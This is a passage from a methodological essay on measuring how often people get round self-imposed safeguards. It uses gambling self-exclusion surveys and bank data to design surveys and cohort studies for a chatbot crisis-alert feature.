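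Surveying only people who gambled in the past year could greatly inflate the breach rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people bar themselves and 30 of them gamble during the bar. Of the other 70, 40 gamble that year but only outside the bar, and 30 do not gamble at all. The survey would miss those last 30, so the breach rate would come out as 43% (30 of 70) instead of 30%.

A clinic sample is even more selective. People who stopped gambling after barring themselves have little reason to seek treatment, so the 68% applies to patients but not to everyone on the register. It may be the most useful figure for clinicians, since it describes the people they treat.

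A scheme's own list of users has the opposite problem, because it includes people who would not gamble anyway, and they lower the breach rate. Gamstop's annual review describes one, a woman who registered so that her partner could not gamble in her name.

The people who most need the bar also seem to be the most likely to breach it. Håkansson and Komzia report that 89% of self-excluders who breached their bar had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems, compared with 69% of those who did not. These figures imply that about 55% of self-excluders with at least a moderate risk had breached, compared with about 25% of the rest. However, the survey measured gambling problems over the past year, so the breach itself may have raised some people's risk scores.

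The Gambling Commission reports that 4% had a way to gamble on their own account while signed up to GAMSTOP, but it doesn't make clear which group the 4% refers to. The notes to the table mention both the full sample of 2,046 respondents and the 223 who had barred themselves at some stage. The figure represents about nine people if it is a share of those 223, but about 82 people, or 37% of the 223, if it is a share of the full sample.

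### When 3% reply

Drawing the sample from a complete register avoids the problems with panels and clinics, but only if people answer. BetStop, Australia's national register, bars people from about 180 licensed online and phone betting companies for three months to life. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which oversees BetStop, commissioned a survey of its users. ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) is unusually transparent about who took part.

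In March 2025 the register had 39,088 current and former users, about a third of whom had agreed to let researchers contact them. The research firm invited 12,876 of these and received 381 replies, a response rate of 3%. The respondents were about 1% of everyone who had ever registered. The GAMSTOP survey had a much larger sample, but its response rate was also just under 3%.

The Australian respondents were much older than registrants in general:

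| Age | All registrants | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 18% | 10% |
| 25–34 | 44% | 26% |
| 35–44 | 23% | 23% |
| 45–54 | 9% | 21% |
| 55–64 | 4% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 8% |

The researchers corrected for this by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. If the weights were based on age alone, each respondent under 25 would count as almost two people and each respondent over 64 as about a quarter of one. This restores the right mix of ages, but the 37 young people who replied may still differ from the roughly 7,000 young people on the register. If those who were still betting ignored the email, weighting gives more influence to the ones who had stopped.

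People who had left the register were also less likely to reply (1.3% did, compared with about 3.5% of current registrants). This suggests that interest in the scheme affected who replied, though it does not prove that people who breached were less likely to reply.

Among people who had bet on sports or races online or by phone before joining the register, 81% said they had stopped completely while on it and another 15% said they had cut down. The 19% who did not report stopping completely are not a reliable measure of the breach rate.

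The 19% could be too low even if every registrant had replied. Respondents were asked how their betting had changed, and a few registrants bet through a relative's account. Someone who did this for a month and then quit could truthfully answer "stopped completely." The 81% also doesn't measure BetStop's effect, because the survey, unlike the Winamax study, did not compare registrants with similar gamblers who had never joined.

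Displacement to in-person betting, which BetStop does not cover, was common, but so was a general decline in gambling. Among all respondents, 16% had increased their in-person betting since joining and 4% had taken it up. Of those who had already been betting in person, however, 63% cut down or stopped. A study that counted every in-person bet as a breach would miss how much less many of these people were gambling.

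The low response rate is a bigger worry. ACMA gives a margin of error of up to five percentage points for questions that nearly everyone answered, but this covers only chance, and assumes that people who replied resemble those who did not. If people who were still betting were less likely to reply, the true figure would be higher. The table shows by how much, under invented assumptions about who replies:

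| Share reported in the survey | If they were half as likely to reply as others | If a third as likely | If twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% used unlicensed operators (GAMSTOP) | 15% | 21% | 4% |
| 19% had not stopped betting (BetStop) | 32% | 41% | 10% |

These figures come from the ratio of people who gambled to people who did not, corrected for the two groups' different reply rates. For GAMSTOP the ratio is 8 to 92. If people who used unlicensed operators were half as likely to reply as those who did not, the first number doubles. The true ratio is then 16 to 92, which means 15% of the total used unlicensed operators.

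The case in the last column seems less plausible than the others, because people tend to be embarrassed about gambling during a bar they chose themselves. It is still possible, since people with a grievance sometimes answer surveys eagerly. Some people who gambled during their bar will reply but hide it, which is a separate problem with its own methods.

The 81% figure is good evidence that many people who join BetStop stop the kind of betting it blocks. It is weak evidence for the exact share who stop, and it gives no reason to believe that four in five people would keep to a different safeguard.

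### Why 8% and 67% can both be right

A much more alarming British figure appeared in April 2025, when SBC News (2025) reported on a survey by Deal Me Out, a gambling-harm prevention organisation. It said 67% of respondents had barred themselves through GAMSTOP but continued to gamble with unlicensed companies. The survey covered 300 adults, 1,250 children and 10 people who make gambling videos and similar content, so it is unclear which respondents the 67% refers to.

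Gamstop (2025) responded in a newsletter for gambling companies. It said the 67% came from 100 people who had used the black market and had experience of gambling addiction. It compared this with its own figure of 8%, from more than 4,600 users, and argued for relying on robust data from a large sample.

Deal Me Out measured the share of people using unlicensed sites who were getting round GAMSTOP, while Ipsos measured the share of people on GAMSTOP who used unlicensed sites. These are different quantities, so a larger sample would not have made Deal Me Out's result comparable with Ipsos's.

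The first row of this table shows how both figures can be true at once. All the numbers in it are invented.

| People on GAMSTOP | Of these, use unlicensed sites | Other people who use unlicensed sites | Share of GAMSTOP users on unlicensed sites | Share of unlicensed sites' users who are on GAMSTOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 400 | 8% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 7,200 | 8% | 10% |

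In the first row, 800 of the 10,000 people on GAMSTOP (8%) use unlicensed sites. Another 400 people who are not on GAMSTOP use those sites, so 67% of the sites' 1,200 users are on GAMSTOP. In the second row, people on GAMSTOP are five times as likely to use unlicensed sites, but the last column is still 67%. In the third row, they are as likely to use the sites as in the first, but the last column falls to 10% because more people who are not on GAMSTOP use the sites.

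So the 67% is not a circumvention rate. To calculate that rate, a researcher would have to multiply the 67% by the number of people who use unlicensed sites and divide by the number on GAMSTOP. The 67% is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whom unlicensed sites attract and whether any of those sites target people who have barred themselves.

Either figure could be inaccurate. The 8% comes from a survey that only about 3% of invited users answered. Deal Me Out's 67% comes from a survey of only people with experience of addiction, which would exclude many casual users of unlicensed sites. Both organisations also have an interest in the answer. Gamstop was defending its own scheme, and Focus Gaming News' *Alarming report warns UK gamblers turning to black market* notes that Deal Me Out receives money from licensed gambling companies, which compete with unlicensed ones.

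The same reversal could easily happen with chatbots. Suppose a clinic sees 100 people who confided suicidal thoughts to an app that alerts nobody, and finds that 67 of them had set up a trusted contact in ChatGPT. A newspaper might report that two thirds of users circumvent the feature. That would be wrong, because the clinic would not have seen the users who stayed in ChatGPT or those who had no crisis.

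### How far the gambling figures apply to chatbots

People get round even broad, well-enforced schemes, which is the most useful lesson for AI companies. Every licensed site in Sweden checks each log-in against the register, yet at least 30% of the self-excluders in the 2022 survey had played at online casinos while barred. It would be surprising if almost nobody circumvented a safeguard that covers only one company's chatbot.

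Chatbot users have no shared register of this kind, so Trusted Contact is more like a bar from a single casino than like Spelpaus. Kotter and colleagues found that between 12% and 75% of people with single-casino bars had gambled elsewhere. That range is too wide to use as an estimate, but it suggests that the Swedish and British surveys may understate how often people would get around Trusted Contact.

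Switching from one well-known chatbot to another is also less risky than leaving the licensed gambling market. Gamblers who leave it may end up with a company that refuses to pay them. In the Deal Me Out survey, 61% of respondents said they had money stolen when they tried to withdraw winnings.

On the other hand, chatbot users may have less reason to move elsewhere. A barred gambler cannot bet at a licensed site, whereas someone with a trusted contact can keep talking to ChatGPT and may decide that a possible alert is acceptable, or even welcome. The ease of moving would raise the rate of circumvention and the weaker motive would lower it, but the gambling surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

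Gambling schemes are also much harder to leave than Trusted Contact. In the BetStop survey, 14% of respondents had tried to cancel their bar early, but only 2% had succeeded, since BetStop requires people to speak to a counsellor or doctor first. GAMSTOP does not lift bars early. With Trusted Contact, some people who would have gone elsewhere under a stricter scheme will switch the safeguard off instead, and a comparison that counted only displacement would miss them.

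Gamblers who bar themselves also differ from Trusted Contact users in how often they are tempted. Three quarters of BetStop's registrants had been betting online or by phone at least once a week before they joined, so most of them probably had frequent occasions to breach. Many people with a trusted contact will go a whole year without a suicidal crisis. If a gambling figure is any use as a rough guide to Trusted Contact, it should be compared with the rate among users who had a crisis, because applying it to everyone enrolled would greatly exaggerate how many people circumvent the feature.

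Researchers could adapt the gambling questions for chatbot users. Asking people with a trusted contact whether they have used another chatbot would count Chloe, whose employer pays for one. It would be better to ask whether, in the past 12 months, they had talked to any chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a way they expected would keep their contact from hearing about it. Researchers could then ask whether they had still wanted the contact in place at the time. They should invite everyone who had enrolled, including people who later removed the contact or stopped using ChatGPT.

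They would also need to send many invitations. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, they would need answers from about 385 people who had a crisis. If one in five enrolled users had one during the year, as in the invented example at the start, they would need about 1,900 respondents. At BetStop's response rate, the company would have to invite roughly 65,000 people, and would still know nothing about the 97% who did not reply.

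## Asking people about behaviour they may hide or misremember

Even if everyone with a trusted contact answered a survey, some of the answers would be wrong, and the errors would not reliably cancel out. Some people would hide their circumvention out of shame, which lowers the measured rate. Others would misremember a period when they were unwell, which could raise or lower it. A few would click through without reading the questions, which raises the rate when few people have really circumvented anything.

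### Why answers go wrong

Someone who admits to getting round an alert also admits that they had a crisis and hid it from a friend who had agreed to help. They may also fear that the company will tighten the feature or that the friend will find out. Using AI at all can carry some stigma. In an experiment described in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could destroy other people's money, and they destroyed more when those people had used a language model more. They were also harsher towards people who said they had not used one than towards people who were seen not to have used one, which suggests that they did not fully believe the denials. This is only indirect evidence about confiding in a chatbot, which could carry much more shame.

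Privacy helps people admit embarrassing things. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked graduates of an American university about things like poor grades, then checked the answers against university records. Graduates admitted more, and more accurately, on an online form than to a telephone interviewer. A survey of chatbot users should probably be online too, and someone other than the chatbot company should run it.

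Memory errors are harder to fix. A person who was manic or barely sleeping may remember only fragments of the week in question. People also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were. If respondents asked about the past 12 months include events from the three months before that, someone with a steady two events a month would report 30 instead of 24, an overcount of 25%. Respondents also have to recall what they wanted at the time, because an act only counts as circumvention if the person still wanted the safeguard, and later events may have changed how they remember this.

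Careless answers distort the results most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people answer and 50 of them (5%) have circumvented a safeguard. If 2% of the other 950 tick "yes" by mistake, the survey reports 69 people (6.9%), and 19 of those 69 answers (28%) are false. At the same error rate, only 14 of 314 "yes" answers would be false if the true rate were 30%, but two thirds would be false if it were 1%.

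An error rate of 2% is plausible. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in poll said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Respondents can also use AI to answer questions without reading them, although *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found few such submissions, most of them from a small group of people. Researchers routinely approved these submissions. Most surveys can tolerate a few bad respondents, but they are a bigger problem when the behaviour being measured is rare.

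### Randomised response

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to protect people who admit to something embarrassing. In a common version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one answers "yes" whatever the truth, anyone who rolls a six answers "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A researcher who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether it is a confession or the result of the die, but can still estimate how common the behaviour is in the whole group.

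About a sixth of the respondents say "yes" because of the die, and two thirds answer the question. So:

observed share of "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3 × true share)

true share = (observed share − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

If 30% say "yes", subtracting the 16.7% that the die accounts for leaves 13.3%, and dividing by two thirds gives a true share of 20%.

The method is less precise than a direct question because a third of the answers carry no information and the division magnifies chance variation in the rest. To reach the same margin of error, it needs about three times as many people if the true share is 20%, and between seven and eight times as many if it is 5%.

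The formula also assumes that people follow the die roll, but many dislike saying "yes" to something they never did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true share is 5% but a quarter of those who roll a one say "no" instead. The observed share falls to 15.8%, less than the die alone should produce, and the formula gives a rate of about −1%. In a real survey, the formula might give 4% when the truth was 10%, and the error would go unnoticed because 4% is believable.

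### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit something without answering a direct question about it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1, the difference of 0.2 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 20% of people.

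That 20% is very imprecise because most of the variation in people's counts comes from meals and other things the researchers are not studying. With 500 people per list and a standard deviation of 1 (the typical distance of a person's count from the average), the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 32%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of 2.5 points. The list experiment would need more than 6,000 people to reduce its margin to five points.

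Carelessness also biases the result. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, so they look like a group in which half the members circumvented their safeguard. If a tenth of respondents did this, the estimate would be 9.5% when the true rate was 5%. Respondents to whom every statement applies also lose their protection, because a count of five reveals that they circumvented their safeguard. Researchers can prevent that by including a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

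### Tests against known behaviour

Researchers long judged these methods mostly by whether they produced higher rates than direct questions, assuming that people hide bad behaviour but never invent it. A better test uses cases where the truth is already known, and such tests have had mixed results.

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) pooled six studies in which researchers knew the correct answer for each person. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods.

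One of the most favourable results for indirect questioning comes from Mississippi, where voters rejected an anti-abortion measure in 2011. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people how they had voted and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions greatly understated the vote against the measure. A list experiment came closer, and randomised response came closer still.

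Other tests found little or no benefit from randomised response. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, interviewed people in Germany who had been convicted of an offence. About 58% admitted it when asked directly and about 60% under randomised response, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For *More Is Not Always Better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had thousands of online workers play dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked whether they had cheated. No version of randomised response beat the direct question, and one popular variant did worse because it made honest players look like cheats.

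Höglinger and Diekmann had found the same fault in 2017 by including questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer "yes". A higher reported rate is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

In *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that randomized response gave lower and less accurate estimated rates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. They attribute this to innocent people worrying that others would take a "yes" required by the die as an admission. Someone whose safeguard involves a friend or partner might feel this worry strongly.

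Whether a list experiment is worthwhile depends on how much people hide. Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed thirty years of list experiments, mainly on political subjects, in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020). They concluded that direct questions are usually off by less than 10 percentage points. If that held for chatbot users, a list experiment with 1,000 people would remove a bias of under 10 points but have a margin of error of 12 points. People may be more ashamed of a suicidal crisis than of a vote, so randomised response may be worth testing on a large sample. With a small sample, a private, well-worded direct question is the better choice.

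### Self-reports compared with logs

People can make large errors in reporting their behaviour even when they aren't ashamed of it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that both logged people's use of phones, social media and other digital media and asked them about it. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about loss of control and similar signs, the correlation with logged use was 0.25.

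Group averages were not much more accurate. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in just 3 of 49 comparisons. The other 46 split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so there is no standard correction. Parry and colleagues also cite studies in which the size of the error depended on how heavily people used their devices and how well they were feeling. This is a serious problem for a survey about crises, because the people whose answers matter most may be the least accurate. The logs also have faults, since some count an app running in the background as use.

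*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their own records and found a somewhat better match. About 60% had reported a range that matched their logged time, within a 25% tolerance, and nearly all the rest had reported too much. 74% correctly reported how often they opened the app.

Researchers have begun to collect both usage records and self-reports from chatbot users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people shared their ChatGPT histories and then answered questions about how often they used chatbots and why. But there does not yet seem to be a chatbot study close to the scale of Parry and colleagues' review, let alone one that checks reports of circumvention.

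The phone studies are a strong reason not to ask chatbot users how many hours they spent or how many times they pressed "continue" during quiet hours. They are weaker evidence against asking whether something happened on the worst night of the year, because a crisis usually stands out. Frequent habits are hard to recall because they blend into daily life, as Parry and colleagues point out. And only Ana could tell researchers whether she still wanted her sister as her contact.

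### Indirect indicators

Surveys can also ask about behaviour that implies circumvention but is less embarrassing to admit, or that people may not recognise as circumvention. The Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, did this in the survey of recent online gamblers mentioned earlier. It asked about things that licensed sites do not allow, and rated how strongly each one implied that the person had used an unlicensed site.

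| Indicator | Commission's rating | Had ever done it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally used an unlicensed site | Near certain | 9% |
| Chose a site because it would not check age or identity | Near certain | 10% |
| Cancelled a withdrawal before the money arrived | Near certain | 10% |
| Disguised their location to reach a site unavailable in Britain | Strong | 9% |
| Deposited cryptocurrency | Strong | 9% |
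| Deposited other virtual assets | Strong | 7% |
| Found a way to gamble on their own account while on GAMSTOP | Strong | 4% |
| Deposited money with a credit card | Weaker | 23% |

The credit card question rates poorly because licensed sites could accept credit cards until 2020, and because some people confuse credit cards with debit cards. The withdrawal question has a similar flaw despite its higher rating. The survey asked whether people had "ever" cancelled a withdrawal, but the ban on cancelling dates from 2021, so some people who said yes may have done it before the ban.

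For later questions, the survey treated people as likely users of unlicensed sites if they admitted intentional use or said "yes" to any of seven other items, including the credit card one. This group contained 668 people, a third of the sample, though only 9% of the sample admitted intentional use. Some of the additional people must really have used unlicensed sites, since people often do not know which sites have a licence. But each added question is also another chance to tick "yes" by accident. If an honest respondent had an independent 2% chance of doing so on each of the seven items, 13% of honest respondents would be counted as likely users.

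People who said they had deposited virtual assets also said "yes" to an average of 70% of the other indicators. The Commission takes this as a sign of deep involvement in the illegal market. It may be, but people who tick "yes" to everything would produce the same pattern.

The GAMSTOP row is the closest to circumvention. The Commission's fuller breakdown shows that its 4% is a share of the whole sample. Among the 223 people who had ever signed up, 40% said they had found a way to gamble. The survey, like the Swedish panels, included only recent gamblers, so this rate doesn't apply to GAMSTOP users in general. Anyone who was on GAMSTOP at the time had either joined in the past few weeks or already got round it. The wording also fails to separate having a way round GAMSTOP from using it. People currently signed up could choose "I still have a way to gamble", which is true of someone who knows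 of a site but has never opened it.

The Commission has turned its refined indicators into an index for its regular national survey. Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, reported the first baseline in November 2026, finding that 1% of British adults and 4% of online gamblers had used illegal sites in the past year. What an indicator measures can change between rounds, though. SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026) describes a large rise in people hiding their location when visiting these sites after the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. The Act also requires age checks on many other kinds of site, so some of these people may have had a VPN running because of those checks.

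For chatbots, a good indicator would be something that few people do except to get round a safeguard. Having a second chatbot is a poor indicator, as Chloe's case shows. Keeping a separate account only for bad nights is a better one, though some people do that purely for privacy.

### How many people to ask

The survey needs a large sample because each screening question rules out most respondents. Suppose 2% of adults have a self-configured safeguard in a chatbot (an invented figure, since no company publishes one). Researchers would have to screen 20,000 adults to find 400 of them. If 80 of the 400 had a crisis in the past year and 24 of those 80 circumvented the safeguard, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would require about 320 people who had a crisis, which means screening roughly 80,000 adults.

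With the same 80 people, more elaborate methods would widen the margin of error, to about 16 points for randomised response and about 44 for a list experiment.

Careless answers also do the most harm at the screening stage. If 2% of the 19,600 adults without a safeguard say by mistake that they have one, 392 people join the 400 real users. If these 392 answer the later questions at random, half will report a crisis, and half of those will report that they got round the safeguard. The survey would then find 276 people reporting a crisis, of whom 122 said they circumvented the safeguard. That gives a rate of 44% instead of 30%, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more precise.

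A company could avoid the screening by letting independent researchers invite its enrolled users directly. That would remove most of the false users and cut the number of invitations, although people may be less candid if they know the company supplied their address.

### A model questionnaire

The invitation should describe a survey about how people use chatbots, without mentioning safeguards, because mentioning them could affect who responds. SBC News (2026) reports a critic's argument that the Gambling Commission's national survey attracts too many gamblers because its invitations present it as a gambling survey. *Gambling Commission GSGB* (Tupikova, 2026) reports the Commission's own warning that the survey may overestimate how many people gamble.

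After consulting people with experience of gambling harm, the Commission asked about "unlicensed" sites, because "illegal" could make respondents think they had broken the law. It first showed them a short explanation of how licensing works and made them wait five seconds before continuing. On the next page, it asked the question and assured them that people who use such sites are not doing anything illegal. A chatbot survey should likewise avoid words such as "evade" or "cheat". It should also let people skip any question and list sources of help on every page.

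| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| 1. In the past 12 months, have you had any of these switched on in a chatbot: a person who gets an alert about you, a limit on your use, instructions you wrote for when you are unwell, or [a feature that does not exist]? | This finds the people with a safeguard. Anyone who picks the invented feature is probably not reading. |
| 2. Which chatbot was it, roughly when did you set it up, and how were you feeling then? | Real users can usually answer, which removes many of the false ones. The answer also separates people who planned ahead from those who enrolled during a crisis. |
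| 3. Since this time last year, have you been through a period that you would call a crisis? How many? | The rate among users who had a crisis needs this as its denominator. |
| 4. Think of the most recent one. What else was happening in your life around then? Was the safeguard on when it began? | Linking the crisis to other events helps people to date it. Someone with no safeguard at the time had nothing to circumvent. |
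| 5. During that time, did you talk to any chatbot about how you were feeling, even once? | "Even once" matters. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* asked about other chatbots that people used more than once a month, which would miss Ana's single night. |
| 6. Some people look for a way to use a chatbot without the alert or limit taking effect, and others don't. Did you? (Yes / No / Not sure / Prefer not to say) | This is the central question. It presents both answers as normal and asks about intention, so Chloe can say "no". Researchers should report "not sure" separately. |
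| 7. If so, did you switch the safeguard off, put things differently, use another account, use another app, or do something else? | The answers show how much circumvention the company's own records would miss. General categories are enough, and more detail could give respondents ideas. |
| 8. Had you decided by then that you no longer wanted the safeguard? Looking back, would you have wanted it to stay on? | Ben would answer "yes" and then "no", which is a change of mind. Ana would answer "no" and then "yes". |
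| 9. Would you let researchers compare your answers with your own chatbot records? | Even a small checked group would show how far to trust the rest. It will be small: *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data, but only a third of those managed to do it. |

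## Cohorts that follow people across accounts and apps

Even with a good questionnaire, people have to recall a year that may include their worst weeks. A cohort study would recruit people when they switch on a safeguard and collect data over the following year. It would follow people rather than accounts, so someone who moved to another app would stay in the study.

Nobody appears to have run such a study for an AI safeguard. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI could invite users to join one once their contact has accepted. People who agreed would say why they set up the safeguard, which chatbots, accounts and devices they use, and whether they had recently been in crisis. They would choose which records to share and answer a few questions each month. OpenAI would report whether the contact was still in place. After each crisis, once the person felt steadier, the researchers would ask the circumvention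 questions from the model questionnaire.

Unlike the Swedish gambling surveys, a cohort recruited at this point includes the people for whom the safeguard worked, and researchers can follow everyone for the same length of time. They also record what people want from the safeguard at the start, before anything goes wrong.

Finding out what participants do outside the enrolled account is harder. Researchers have tried device tracking, donated chat histories and bank records, mostly for other purposes.

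### Metered panels

In a metered panel, people let software record what they do on their devices. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used one to link people's chatbot use with their web browsing in the United States and Britain in February 2026. The software logged the time and length of each prompt and response, along with the websites people visited. The researchers, who work for Scrunch AI, did not extract the text of any conversation and do not disclose the size of the panel.

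In a cohort, a meter like this could show that Grace, the invented user who moved to a rival's app, opened the rival chatbot eleven minutes after ChatGPT warned her of a possible alert, but not what she wrote there. It would miss the switch if she used the rival's phone app, because the panel covers chatbots only in a web browser.

One of the panel's results shows how much incomplete tracking can matter. About 38% of chatbot sessions had no other web activity around them among people with at least one day of recorded browsing in the month, compared with 27% among people with recorded browsing on all 28 days. Heavy browsers may behave differently, but the meter probably also missed some browsing by the others. Iannelli and Ai therefore treat a gap in the record as missing information, not as proof that nothing happened. A cohort study should treat a night with no recorded activity the same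 way.

Other panels have different gaps. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, which is long enough to show how a household's habits changed after it took up ChatGPT. But the data cover only home computers, so they mix one person's chats with a partner's and leave out phones. A user who switched from a computer to a phone would appear to have stopped using chatbots.

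*Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of people in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy used at least one device or browser that the panel did not track. Whether tracking was incomplete depended mainly on the number and type of devices people had, and less on personal characteristics, so weighting the sample by age or sex would do little to correct the problem. The University of Oxford's account of the study recommends encouraging participants to install the tracker on every device and browser they use, and adding survey questions to find out what it misses.

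Computers are a poor guide to one person's behavior because people often share them. *When survey science met web tracking*, which catalogues the errors in this kind of data, reports that participants in a Spanish panel shared more than 60% of their desktop computers but only 9% of their smartphones. A phone is therefore the best device for following one person, but browser-based meters miss chatbot apps on phones.

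Some meters also let people pause tracking or exclude websites. Someone who does not want their sister to hear about a conversation may not want researchers to know about it either. The meter should at least record when it was off, so that researchers do not mistake a pause for inactivity.

### Donated chat histories

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The 300 participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to obtain their chat histories, which together contained about 138,000 conversations going back as far as December 2022. Unlike the metered panel's data, these histories include the text of the conversations, so a researcher could recognise one about suicide. Participants wrote most of the text before they heard of the study, so the study is unlikely to have influenced it.

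The study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT. That made sense for studying long-term habits, but it would exclude accounts like the one Farid, another invented user, opened to avoid an alert. A cohort that includes such accounts would need to accept those with a single conversation.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, extended the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using data from 613 users (310 on ChatGPT, 102 on Claude, 100 on Grok and 101 on DeepSeek). The researchers do not report linking one person's histories across chatbots, so the data cannot show anyone moving between them. They did convert the companies' different file formats into one, which a cohort would also have to do to put Grace's histories from ChatGPT and its rivals on one timeline.

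Donation depends on people declaring their accounts. Farid could donate the history from his main account and not mention the other one, or delete a conversation before requesting the file. Adding a meter would help to catch both omissions. If the meter logged ChatGPT prompts at two in the morning and the donated history had nothing from that night, the participant had probably deleted the conversation, used another account or shared the device with someone else, and the researchers would have to ask which.

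### Bank records

A bank can follow a customer across many gambling companies. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling bank transaction analysis, Part 1* examined records from Monzo, a British digital bank whose customers can block card payments to gambling companies. It compared 353 gamblers' records from the week before and the week after they first switched on the block.

Of them, 160 gambled by card in the week before and 14 in the week after. The report gives these as 58% and 5%, but 160 out of 353 is 45%, so the percentages seem to be based on a smaller group. Average deposits fell from £22.90 a day to £1.

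As with the Winamax customers, part of the fall probably reflects unusually heavy deposits beforehand, since these people usually deposited £6.90 a day. Some of the 14 may not have circumvented the block. Eleven of the gamblers switched it off again within the week, and some payments made before the block may have reached the account afterwards.

The researchers also checked whether people had turned to cash. In the week before the block, 111 of the gamblers withdrew cash, compared with 113 in the week after. The average withdrawn rose slightly, from £4.20 to £5 a day. The Behavioural Insights Team considers this perhaps the strongest sign that people were not replacing card gambling with cash. It is reasonable evidence against a large shift, but a few people could have switched without changing the average much, and a week gave them little time to find a workaround.

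The records also leave out payments from other banks and e-wallets. Few people used a digital-only bank for their main account at the time, so many of the 353 probably had a card from another bank. The report cites research by the Personal Finance Research Centre suggesting that between 15% and 35% of people with a gambling block had circumvented it. That figure covers circumvention at any time and by any route, so it does not contradict the 14 people found in one week of Monzo's records.

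Bank records would be much less useful for studying chatbot use. They could show that someone had started paying for a rival service, but not that someone had opened a free account.

| Source of data | Farid's second account at the same company | Grace's use of a rival's app | A conversation on a friend's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered panel | Recorded in a tracked browser, but not as a separate account | Recorded in a tracked browser, often missed in a phone app | Missed |
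| Donated histories | Included only if he declares it | Included only if she donates that history too | Missed, unless the person used an account they later donate |
| Bank records | Visible only if he pays for it | Visible only if she pays for it | Missed |

The last column is the reason a cohort would still need to ask people what they did.

### Who agrees to share their data

Many people refuse to be tracked. *When survey science met web tracking* cites a study of panels in nine countries in which the share of invited people who agreed to install a tracking meter ranged from 28% in the United States to 53% in Colombia. People who agree may differ from those who refuse in the behaviour a study is meant to measure.

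For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and offered an extra $20 to those who shared their chats. Only 237 (21%) did. Donors tended to have used the service for longer than those who declined, to confide more in chatbots and to have lower well-being, and they were more likely to be single. The study's table indicates that heavier users were less likely to donate, but the text describes donors as heavier users, so the direction of that difference is unclear.

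To correct for these differences, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which has two linked equations. The first predicts who will donate from facts known about everyone in the survey. The second analyses the donors' chats, allowing for the possibility that some unmeasured trait, such as openness, influenced both the decision to donate and the content of the chats.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the first equation, which in this study used length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It left out well-being and willingness to confide, although both were related to donating. Selection models also work best when they include a variable that affects whether people donate but not the behaviour being studied. A cohort could create such a variable by offering a random half of its participants $10 for their histories and the other half $30. If more people donated at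 $30 and those donors had a higher rate of circumvention, the people who still refused might well have a higher rate too.

A statistical model of who donates cannot recover what donors leave out. Zhang and colleagues considerately let participants choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages. Donors shared an average of about 20 sessions each. In a study of circumvention, a participant could easily hold back the one session that mattered.

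### Who stays

Participants also drop out of cohorts after joining. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) followed people in Ontario who were ending a self-exclusion and returning to gambling. Of the 235 who completed the first survey, 107 answered again after six months and 113 after twelve. When someone answered only one of the later surveys, the researchers used that answer for both, which kept more people in the analysis but hid any change between the two dates.

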